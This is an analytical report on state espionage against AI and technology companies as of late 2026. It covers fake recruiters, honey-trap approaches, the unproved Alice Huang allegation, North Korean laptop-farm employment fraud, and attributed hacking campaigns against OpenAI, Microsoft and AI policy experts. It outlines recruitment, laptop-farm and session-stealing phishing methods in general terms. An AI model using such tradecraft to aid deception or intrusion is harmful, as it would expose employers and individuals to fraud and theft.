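Defenders of openness can cite larger numbers than its critics can. According to the Carnegie study, the United States gained a net 2,145 top researchers through migration in 2025, while China lost a net 1,729. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites an analysis by The Economist that found 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. Shutting out Chinese researchers would also slow China less than it once would have. More than half of the researchers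 behind DeepSeek's main papers have never been affiliated with an institution outside China, according to the Hoover Institution (2026).

Broad screening also flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers apply to visit American AI laboratories and five of them intend to collect secrets. A check that flags four of the five and 5 percent of the rest would turn away about 54 people, about 50 of them innocent.

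The evidence supports narrow rules better than broad ones. Asking visitors to declare military employers, requiring staff to disclose second jobs, and restricting access to a sponsor's confidential designs all address conduct that investigators have documented, and they place little burden on honest people. The case for excluding Chinese students in general is much weaker. A general ban would stop some people who gather intelligence, but nobody knows how many, and most of the researchers it excluded would probably do their work in China instead.

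## False recruiters and false job applicants

Recruiters for a talent programme usually admit that the job is in China. An intelligence officer who poses as a recruiter hides who the employer is, because few people with access to secrets would knowingly work for a foreign spy service. Job applicants can also deceive employers. North Korean workers have got remote jobs at hundreds of American companies by pretending to be American.

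### From a paid report to a request for secrets

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, worked for Chinese intelligence and described the method when he pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020. It had four steps:

1. **Contact.** After Yeo gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that they were intelligence officers. In 2018 he advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, about 90 percent of them from American military and government staff with security clearances.
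2. **Selection.** Yeo also searched a professional networking site for suitable people. His handlers told him to find out whether they were unhappy at work or short of money.
3. **Paid report.** He paid a US Army officer at the Pentagon at least $2,000 to write about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China.
4. **Request for secrets.** In November 2019 Yeo flew back to the United States, planning to ask the officer for classified information. Agents stopped him at the airport and arrested him.

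The report in step three may contain nothing secret. Payment for it gets the writer used to taking the client's money and leaves a record that the recruiter can later use to threaten the writer.

Yeo received 14 months in prison for acting as an illegal foreign agent. In 2017 a recruiter on LinkedIn introduced Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, to a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory travelled to Shanghai, brought home a phone set up for secret messages, and used it to send classified material. He received $25,000 and was later sentenced to 20 years in prison.

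Neither case involved AI, but the same method could be used on AI engineers with little change. Suppose a consultancy offers an engineer $500 for a report on published training methods, then $1,500 for an opinion on which methods the leading companies prefer, and then $4,000 for a list of what the engineer's own employer tried and abandoned. The first report is harmless, but the third probably gives away a trade secret. Legitimate firms also pay engineers to brief investors, so the first two requests would not look strange.

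### How often it happens

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021) that the service had seen "over 10,000 disguised approaches from foreign spies" on professional networking sites. In October 2023 he said that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

The first figure counts approaches by spies from every country, while the second counts people whom Chinese spies approached, so the two don't establish that the problem doubled in two years. Neither figure shows how many people replied or gave anything away. But online approaches take so little effort that a service could fail almost every time and still benefit. If one in a thousand of the 10,000 approaches had worked, foreign services would have gained ten sources.

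In November 2025 MI5 warned Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles of supposed recruiters, which it said were fronts for espionage by China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). According to 1News' *MI5 warns UK MPs that Chinese spies are trying to reach them* (2025), a British minister said the targets also included economists, think-tank consultants and government officials. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication".

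In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alert. The alert's original text, the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, blames China's military intelligence services rather than the Ministry of State Security (MSS). If both attributions are right, at least two Chinese services recruit this way.

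The agencies describe nearly the same steps as in Yeo's case, with some newer details. Officers advertise on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork for foreign-policy or defence analysts, and rank the CVs by likely access to sensitive information. They interview by video, if at all, and ask for a trial report on a subject such as trade or the Indo-Pacific. Then they say the client needs more privileged information and move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often through an account belonging to someone the applicant has never met.

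The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* called the alert the partnership's first joint bulletin of its kind, and reported that recruiters are increasingly waiting for applicants instead of writing to targets. This helps the recruiter because an unexpected message from a stranger may arouse suspicion, whereas an applicant has chosen to get in touch and hopes to make a good impression.

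The alert says investigations have led to prosecutions and lost security clearances, but it names no cases. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and accused the Five Eyes of being the real spies. The court records of Yeo and Mallory make it hard to believe that the allegation is entirely fabricated, though they can't confirm the claim that recruiters now work on a larger scale.

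The alert does not mention AI companies. It lists academics, think-tank staff and anyone with links to economic policy among those at risk, so an AI policy researcher would fit the description better than an engineer who trains models.

### Approaches in person

The New York Times investigation of December 2026 looked directly at AI companies. Court records support its account of cases such as Linwei Ding's and Abdulrahman Alfozan's. Its account of personal approaches relies on its interviews, more than 20 in all, with company staff, security specialists and former law enforcement employees, according to IANS.

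The fullest description came from the Google engineer whom a woman approached at a New York gym. She said she came from a small California town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her.

A shared home town is a good cover story because it creates trust quickly and a spy may be able to find the town in an engineer's online profile. It is also a common coincidence. Without knowing what else Google's investigators found, an outsider can't tell how they went from an odd conversation to concluding that she was most likely a spy.

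A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey-trap incidents, in which someone uses romantic or sexual interest to get at secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. No starting number has been published, so it is unclear how many incidents there were. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all issued new advice to staff in 2026, and people who have just read a warning will report more suspicions. The true number of approaches may well have risen too, since the secrets have become more valuable, but the estimate can't separate a rise in approaches from a rise in reporting.

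The companies' advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. That would deny innocent employees professional opportunities, and a recruiter who offers friendship or consulting work has no reason to prefer single men.

The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that leading AI companies also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners cannot read them. It adds that Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to its core datasets. The article gets Alfozan's name and age wrong, so its other details may also be unreliable.

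Former intelligence officials think the romantic approach gets too much attention. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes agents who pose as investors, large customers, headhunters or industry advisers. They build a friendship, which puts the target less on guard than flirtation does. Aaron Brown, formerly of the CIA, says they go after assistants, board members and ordinary engineers as well as chief executives. AI helps them compile a file on the target and produce convincing accounts and fake voice messages. These are informed opinions, and the article does not give the number of such operations.

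### The allegation about Alice Huang

American officials reportedly believe that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, gathered information for Beijing while she was close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chip designer Nvidia. The two are not related. The allegation is unproved, but it has drawn more attention than all the other suspected approaches combined.

Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. In late 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and it later handed the case to the Justice Department. Surveillance of her during that investigation revealed her relationship with Jensen Huang. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that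 US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing.

Surveillance can show that two people were close, but showing that she passed on what she learned would require more evidence, such as a message to an intelligence officer. Officials have published no such evidence. Accounts of what officials believe also differ. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says only that, according to US officials, she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, which could mean anything from answering questions once to taking orders for years.

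Three House chairmen called the executive Alice Huang an intelligence asset in a November letter prompted by the Times report, according to AsiaOne's *Key Republicans seek briefing from Nvidia CEO over Chinese spy allegations* (2026).

The denials cover different things:

- China's foreign ministry dismissed the spying claim as a smear campaign, according to AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).
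- Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that it had not investigated her over alleged ties to China. (Singapore has confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed for suspected fraud.)
- Megaspeed denied diverting chips. It also said that she had left more than a year earlier, as Viviani (2026), in *Megaspeed*, reported.
- Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security.

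China would deny the claim whether or not it was true, and Singapore said only that its own authorities did not look into it. Nvidia was better placed to know, but in the same period it said investigators had "debunked" the smuggling claims against Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had in fact put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to examine some of the chips.

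That sworn testimony was mostly about smuggling. Jensen Huang conceded for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had no evidence that Alice Huang was a spy, did not believe she was one, and had learned of the suspicion from the media. ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026) reported that he had once held a security clearance and, on his lawyers' advice, had not told the government about the relationship.

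His belief is weak evidence, because a competent agent would have convinced him and he has strong reasons to want it to be true. The failure to disclose shows poor security at the top of Nvidia but does not establish what she did.

Examining the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had access to could eventually produce better evidence. Nvidia's CEO told a senator that he had returned them to the company. Asked whether the Senate could have them examined, he replied, "I'd love to cooperate," according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Signs of copying or spyware would strengthen the allegation considerably, but finding neither would weaken it only a little, since she could have learned a great deal from conversation.

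In the opinion piece *Alice Huang*, Desmond Shum (2026), a businessman who worked in China for two decades, suspects that she was instead mainly a commercial fixer who fronted for other people's business interests. He relies on Chinese-language investigations of her earlier deals, which drew on corporate and court records. Buying billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips would be reason enough to cultivate Nvidia's chief executive. Shum's theory is also unproved, and a fixer can also pass information to a spy agency.

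The spying allegation should be judged separately from the smuggling investigation, because proof that Megaspeed sent chips to China would not show that Alice Huang collected secrets for the Chinese state. Based on the evidence published by early December 2026, the allegation against her should be classed as "reported from unnamed sources".

James Gaylord, a retired FBI supervisor, told Winton and Jarvie that he bluntly warns technology executives to ask why a much younger woman finds them so fascinating. The advice is sensible for people with valuable secrets, but it is not evidence that any particular woman is a spy.

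### How North Koreans get American jobs

North Korea sends IT workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, where they apply for remote jobs under false names. American sanctions forbid companies to employ them, so the workers have to hide both who they are and where they are. American prosecutors have described how the scheme works:

1. The worker obtains an American identity. It may be stolen, or its owner may rent it out.
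2. Using that identity, the worker applies for a software job and passes the interviews, sometimes with a stand-in or altered pictures.
3. The company posts a laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home. The address belongs to a paid helper in the United States.
4. The helper plugs in the laptop and installs remote-access software, or attaches a device that lets someone control it from elsewhere. The worker logs in from abroad, and the company sees an American internet connection.
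5. The salary goes to an account that the helper or the worker controls, and then overseas.

A home that holds many such laptops is called a *laptop farm*. When agents searched Christina Chapman's house in Arizona in 2023, they found more than 90 computers, with notes on the company and stolen identity that went with each. She had also shipped 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

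Besides looking after computers, some helpers pose as the employee. Three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia had let workers use their names, and two of them took drug tests that employers required of the supposed employee. One of the two, a serving American soldier, earned about $51,000 from the scheme.

AI has made it easier for false applicants to get and keep jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operators had used its model Claude to prepare applications, pass coding tests and do the daily work, and that some seemed unable to program without it. Employers can therefore no longer assume that someone who does the job well has the training listed on their CV.

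### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented American cases involve the helpers, because the workers themselves are out of reach.

| Defendants | Companies deceived | American identities used | Proceeds | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 309 | 68 stolen | Over $17 million | 8½ years (July 2025) |
| Minh Vong, Maryland | At least 13 | His own | Over $970,000 | 15 months (December 2025) |
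| Five people whose guilty pleas prosecutors announced in November 2025 | More than 136 | More than 18 | Over $2.2 million | 5 years for one, the Ukrainian identity broker Oleksandr Didenko (February 2026) |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 | More than 80 | Over $5 million | 9 years, and 7 years 8 months (April 2026) |

Adding up the columns could count the same company more than once, since it may have hired workers from more than one group. The amounts are mostly salaries and leave out what the companies spent on investigations and repairs, which prosecutors put at $3 million or more in the Wang case.

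The farms in these cases were part of a larger network. In June 2025 the Justice Department said agents had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

### Files from an AI defence contractor

One employer in the Wang case was a California defence contractor that develops equipment that uses AI. According to the indictment, someone overseas used the company's laptop to access its files without permission between 19 January and 2 April 2024. The stolen data included technical information marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. Sending such information abroad without a licence can be a crime even if the sender was allowed to read it at work.

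This case is the clearest public link between the North Korean scheme and AI technology, but the files concerned military equipment, and prosecutors did not report the theft of a large AI model or the methods for training one. In their announcement, they identified the intruder only as an overseas co-conspirator and did not trace the files to a North Korean weapons laboratory.

The fraud and the theft also rank differently on the four degrees of state involvement. American officials say the North Korean government sends the workers abroad and takes most of their pay, which would make the employment fraud "ordered". To call the theft "ordered" as well, prosecutors would need evidence that someone in Pyongyang had asked for the contractor's files.

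### Wages, extortion or technology

Money is the best-supported motive. A United Nations panel estimated that North Korea's IT workers earn the country between $250 million and $600 million a year, and American agencies said in 2022 that the government keeps up to 90 percent of their wages. In December 2024 prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans with a six-year scheme that had brought in at least $88 million. Managers had ordered each worker to earn at least $10,000 a month.

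Chapman's victims included a television network, a carmaker and an aerospace company, a mix that makes more sense for someone seeking wages than for a spy seeking particular technologies. Her scheme brought in an average of about $55,000 per company, less than many American programmers earn in a year.

Extortion often seems to come later. The same 14 defendants allegedly stole source code from some employers and threatened to publish it unless the companies paid. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had demanded ransom for company data after employers discovered them. The security firm Secureworks described a contractor who began copying files soon after starting work. After his employer dismissed him for poor performance, it received a six-figure ransom demand. His early copying suggests he had planned for dismissal from the start. Some workers steal money directly. In June 2025 prosecutors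 charged four North Koreans with taking more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers.

The defence contractor's files are the best evidence that these schemes aim to obtain technology, and Vong's case shows how such theft could happen. He got a job on a software contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, and someone in China did the work from his government-approved laptop. A worker in that position could copy sensitive files even if no one had planned it when the worker applied.

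The cases suggest that most of the workers apply for the pay, and that some steal whatever they find useful once inside. The record probably understates the theft of technology, because salaries leave bank records and companies notice ransom demands, while a worker who copies files that the job requires may leave no sign. The distinction between seeking money and seeking technology may not matter much for AI companies, because North Korea could sell a leading company's training methods to a country with the computing power, which it lacks, to make full use of them.

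Anthropic has told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. Rejecting applicants from particular countries would not keep them out, because they apply as Americans, often under a real American's name. Meeting new employees in person to check their documents and hand them their laptops would work much better. A determined group could still send a helper to the meeting, but it would need a different helper for each job, and each would have to show their face to an employer.

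## Reported state intrusions into AI and technology companies

A state can steal a company's secrets by breaking into its network, without recruiting an employee. As of early December 2026, no public source documents a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). The best-documented theft of technical secrets from an AI developer's own systems happened at OpenAI in 2023, and the company's executives blamed a private individual.

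### How analysts attribute an intrusion

Analysts first group together attacks that look like the work of the same people. They then try to establish where those people are, who employs them and whether a government asked for the attack. They rely on five kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead:

- **Infrastructure** is the servers, domain names and email accounts that hackers use. OpenAI (2025) connected a ChatGPT account to a phishing group partly because someone had registered it with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Servers are weaker evidence than a personal account, because hackers rent them from ordinary hosting companies and a different customer may have had the same server a month earlier.
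- **Tools** can link attacks if the malicious software is rare. But hackers share, sell and copy software, and some of it is free for anyone to download.
- **Working hours** suggest a time zone, as in the case of the Chimera group that broke into Taiwanese chip companies. China's time zone is also that of Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, and hackers can forge the times recorded in their files.
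- **Targets** suggest who would want the information. This reasoning can become circular if analysts blame China for every attack on an AI company because China wants AI.
- **Secret intelligence**, such as an intercepted order, can identify the person who gave it. It may be the best evidence of all, but outsiders cannot check it.

Hackers sometimes plant false clues. American prosecutors say Russian military intelligence officers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware built to look like North Korea's.

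Proofpoint found that in May 2024 a group it calls UNK_SweetSpecter emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The hackers used a variant of an old spying program that is popular with Chinese speakers, and analysts had found traces of Chinese in earlier attacks. One of the group's new domain names had briefly shared a server address with an old one. Some timestamps were forged. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, but could not link the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. The evidence suggests that the hackers spoke Chinese and were interested in AI, but they could have been officers, contractors or thieves hoping to find a buyer.

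Identifying the hackers' employer doesn't always establish which of the four degrees of state involvement applies. Hipolito (2025), in *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks*, described a group that a 2020 American indictment had tied to a private contractor in the Chinese city of Chengdu. A contractor's theft would be "ordered" if an official had told it what to steal, but at most "rewarded" if it stole the files first and offered them to officials later.

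Security firms often use different names for the same group. *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics* (Paganini, 2025) lists 16 other names for APT41, including Brass Typhoon and Wicked Panda. Each firm sees mainly the attacks on its own customers, so one may attribute attacks to a single group while another attributes them to two. Firms also have their own naming systems. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese groups and "Blizzard" for Russian ones, while CrowdStrike, an American security firm, uses "Panda" for Chinese groups and "Chollima", the name of a mythical winged horse, for North Korean ones. Proofpoint uses the prefix "UNK" until it has seen enough of a group to give it a "TA" number.

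Security firms often use different names for the same hacking group, so a reader may mistake one attack for several. When three firms attribute an attack to the same group, they may not have reached that conclusion independently, since they read each other's reports.

### From Google in 2009 to OpenAI in 2026

The table separates attempts from entries, in which hackers or their software got into a system, and from thefts.

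| Target and date | Who is blamed | What happened | AI secrets known to be taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Hackers in China | Theft of intellectual property | None identified |
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | A private individual | Theft | Design details |
| Microsoft's email service, 2023 | China (Storm-0558) | Theft of emails | None |
| Microsoft's own email and code, 2023–24 | Russia (Midnight Blizzard) | Theft of emails, access to source code | None identified |
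| OpenAI staff, May 2024 | China-based hackers (SweetSpecter) | Attempt | None |
| OpenAI's app-signing process, March 2026 | North Korea | Entry by malicious software | None found |
| AI policy experts, February and July 2026 | China-aligned hackers (TA419) | Attempt | None reported |

**Google.** In January 2010, Google's *A new approach to China* disclosed an attack "originating from China that resulted in the theft of intellectual property". Google had detected the attack a month earlier and found that the hackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. It did not say what the hackers had taken. The phrase "originating from China" refers only to where the attack came from, and Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, wrote the day after Google's post that the Chinese government's role was unclear. The hackers had also tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese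 human rights activists. A commercial rival would have had little use for those accounts, so targeting them is better evidence of a state interest than the theft itself.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes this account to two unnamed people. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the stolen details were closer to algorithmic secrets than to model weights.

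OpenAI's executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and noted that no customer information had been stolen. They may well have been right about the hacker, but no law enforcement agency could check this at the time, and the Times did not report the breach until more than a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, responded to the breach with a memo warning the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. Because he was warning about what a state could do, his memo is not evidence that a state was behind this breach.

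**Microsoft.** In 2023 the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of the company's signing keys to break into email accounts. TechTarget explained that Microsoft's service opens a mailbox when it receives a digital pass signed with such a key, so the hackers could forge passes to other people's mailboxes. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* puts the victims at 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. The hackers were not after AI technology, but Raimondo's department runs the export controls on AI chips, so her email could have revealed American plans for AI.

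SC Media describes the group behind the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack as linked to China's Ministry of State Security. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an official American review which found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. AI developers also depend on large cloud companies, so a similar theft could expose a developer that had made no mistake of its own.

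Microsoft disclosed a separate breach in January 2024 and blamed it on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The hackers had read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, at first apparently to find out what Microsoft knew about them. In March, Microsoft said the hackers had used stolen information to access some of its source code. It did not say that any of this code was for AI models.

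**SweetSpecter.** The AI organisation in Proofpoint's analysis was OpenAI. The hackers emailed employees, posing as ChatGPT users with a technical problem, and attached a file that would have given them control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) says the company's security systems blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The hackers also wrote to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters do not protect. OpenAI says the whole campaign failed but does not report separately on those messages.

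OpenAI relied on an unnamed "credible source" to attribute the campaign to a suspected China-based group. It credited Proofpoint for an image of one of the emails, so the two companies' accounts are probably not independent. OpenAI also found and banned ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the hackers. The users had asked about software weaknesses, among other things, which supports the view that they were hackers but is little evidence of whom they worked for.

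The closest thing to a state-attributed intrusion at an AI developer in 2026 came through Axios, a free software component that developers download about 100 million times a week. On 31 March, hackers published infected versions of it, and an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one. That process had access to the certificate that assures Mac users that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or intellectual property.

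Several firms blame North Korea for the Axios attack, though under different names. Microsoft attributes it to Sapphire Sleet, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*, and CrowdStrike (2026) attributes it to Stardust Chollima. Google has also linked it to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) by Axios, a news outlet unrelated to the software. This agreement makes the attribution more credible than SweetSpecter's. But the hackers infected a component used worldwide, and there is no sign that they chose OpenAI as a target.

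### The campaign against AI policy experts

TA419, by contrast, chose its targets carefully. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how the group impersonated prominent economists and AI experts in phishing emails in July 2026. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) identifies one of them as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. The emails invited people to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls. In February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the US military's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The request was believable because the dispute over the military's use of Claude was then in the news.

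The hackers wrote the first message to start a conversation and sent a link only after the target replied. The link led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that could capture a logged-in session as well as a password, so two-factor authentication would not necessarily have protected the victim.

Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a university research centre, received one of the July emails. He told Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" (report carried by ChinaTechNews, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). He checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. The campaign targeted fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers got into anyone's account.

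Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, infrastructure and targets. TA419's earlier activity is stronger evidence than its interest in American AI policy, which chip companies and many governments share. Since at least April 2025, the group had also targeted American and Japanese defence contractors and think tanks, and it had registered a web address resembling that of a Japan–Taiwan exchange body. That combination fits China's interests better than most other countries'. However, Proofpoint did not directly link the group to the Chinese government, so "China-aligned" does not imply that China ordered the operations.

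Proofpoint inferred "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". If so, TA419 was at least partly after plans.

### What CrowdStrike's percentages measure

In June 2026 CrowdStrike published a report on threats to technology companies between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026. CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector to China-linked hackers. It also said that one North Korean group, Famous Chollima, was responsible for 47 percent of state-sponsored interactive intrusions, in which a person operates inside the network by hand.

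These two figures cannot be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100 percent. TechInformed explains that the first comes from a breakdown that leaves out Famous Chollima, whose fraudulent IT workers are so numerous that they would have skewed it:

- China: 58.5 percent
- North Korea (other groups): 22 percent
- Iran: 14.6 percent
- Russia: 4.9 percent

Including Famous Chollima puts North Korea ahead of China. If both figures count the same kind of intrusion, the breakdown covers only the remaining 53 percent. China's share of the total is then 58.5 percent of 53, or about 31 percent, and North Korea's is about 59 percent. These shares are approximate because CrowdStrike uses slightly different terms for the two counts. Excluding the IT workers is reasonable in a study of espionage, because most of them want wages, but China leads only if they are excluded. Criminals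 accounted for 65 percent of hands-on activity, more than all the states together.

The announcement does not give the number of intrusions. The four shares exactly match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, though larger totals could also produce them. The percentages may therefore be based on only a few dozen cases.

Insurance Journal notes that CrowdStrike did not identify the companies targeted. The sector includes hardware, chips, software and IT consulting, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the victims, if any, develop AI.

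The claim about AI also became stronger as it spread. In an online summary, CrowdStrike wrote that the Chinese operations "appear to be driven" by an interest in technology and intellectual property, and that AI is "likely" a high-value target. Its press release said the hackers were stepping up espionage to steal AI capabilities. Two days later, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the groups "are stealing valuable AI technology". The published examples best support the cautious version. One group tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations in several industries. Another targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government messages.

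CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, but it also has real data because it sees attacks on its customers' networks. Its commercial interest is therefore a better reason to distrust the headline than the counts. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said that China "opposes hacking activities" and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The embassy did not address any particular intrusion, which would have been difficult because no victims were named.

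Even perfectly accurate counts of detected intrusions would not reveal how much hackers stole. Suppose a firm detects 41 state intrusions, 24 of them China-linked. Both scenarios below fit that result:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked intrusions detected | 24 | 24 |
| Other states' intrusions detected | 17 | 17 |
| Chance of detecting a China-linked intrusion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
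| Chance of detecting another state's intrusion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| China-linked intrusions that took place | 48 | 240 |
| Other states' intrusions that took place | 170 | 34 |
| China's true share | 22% | 88% |

Not every intrusion ends in theft, either. If valuable files left the company in half of the China-linked intrusions in scenario B, there were 120 thefts, but if that happened in only one in 50, there were about five. Calculating a theft rate would also require the number of companies at risk.

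### Whether a state has taken a frontier model's weights

The newest reports about model weights concern weak security, not a known theft. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government.

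Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the method, but the company's own August risk report reached a similar conclusion. The report treated state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could meet a standard that covered them.

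In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused Chinese companies of copying models on a large scale through distillation, not of stealing weights.

The lack of a documented theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may fail to notice the copying, or may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about the forum breach. A government that had the weights could run the model in secret. Silence from a listed company is slightly stronger evidence, since American securities rules generally require it to disclose a breach within four working days of judging it material. But the US government can delay a disclosure on national security grounds, and the rules do not help if the company has not discovered the theft.

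## Intelligence agencies' public warnings and the gaps in the record

Intelligence agencies may know of thefts that the victims have missed or kept quiet about. They can intercept a foreign service's messages or recruit one of its officers, which no security firm or newspaper can do. But they mostly publish their conclusions without the evidence, and their public statements contain little about the theft of AI.

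### What the agencies have claimed

| Warning | Main claim | Confidence stated | Evidence published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes security chiefs, October 2023 | China steals technology on an unprecedented scale | None | A British count of online approaches; an unnamed Australian case |
| Dutch services, February 2024 | A Chinese state-sponsored hacker entered a defence research network | High | A technical report on the malware |
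| US threat assessment, March 2025 | China plans to overtake the US in AI by 2030, and has stolen intellectual property | "Almost certainly" for the plan, none for the theft | "Hundreds of gigabytes" stolen; a share of court cases as of 2021 |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | China aims to overtake the US in AI by 2030 | None | None |
| FBI video, 2026 | Spies recruit through fake consultancies and take remote jobs | None reported | No figures reported |
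| MI5, September 2026 | A China-linked institute passed British AI research to Chinese intelligence | "May", for the number of researchers used | None reported |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, wrote in its annual threat assessment that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 (ODNI, 2025). In American intelligence writing, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent. The judgment was safe because China's government had published its 2030 goal eight years earlier.

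ODNI stated as fact, with no such phrase, that China had stolen "hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property from companies on three continents. The weights of a single large AI model can take up more space than that. ODNI added that "as much as 80 percent" of American economic espionage cases as of 2021 involved Chinese entities. This appears to be the Justice Department's figure for prosecutions that alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. If so, ODNI restated an allegation as fact, using a figure that was already four years old.

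A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) dropped the "almost certainly" and stated that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030", without giving new evidence for the firmer wording. It also dropped the claim about stolen intellectual property. In 2025 ODNI had listed theft, hacking and talent recruitment among the ways China was speeding up its technology, whereas in 2026 it said China was making progress in spreading AI through talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence at the time, repeated the 2030 claim to the Senate and did not mention AI theft either.

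The omission is weak evidence that theft had declined. ODNI limits the assessment to the most serious threats, mainly over the coming year, and Gabbard told senators that its structure followed the president's National Security Strategy. The White House was also pursuing calmer relations with Beijing. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the assessment gave AI a much larger place than in 2024 or 2025 but also left out AI-made disinformation, a major topic two years earlier. An otherwise favourable review in The National Interest (2026) criticised the agencies for hedging on specific cyber operations then under way.

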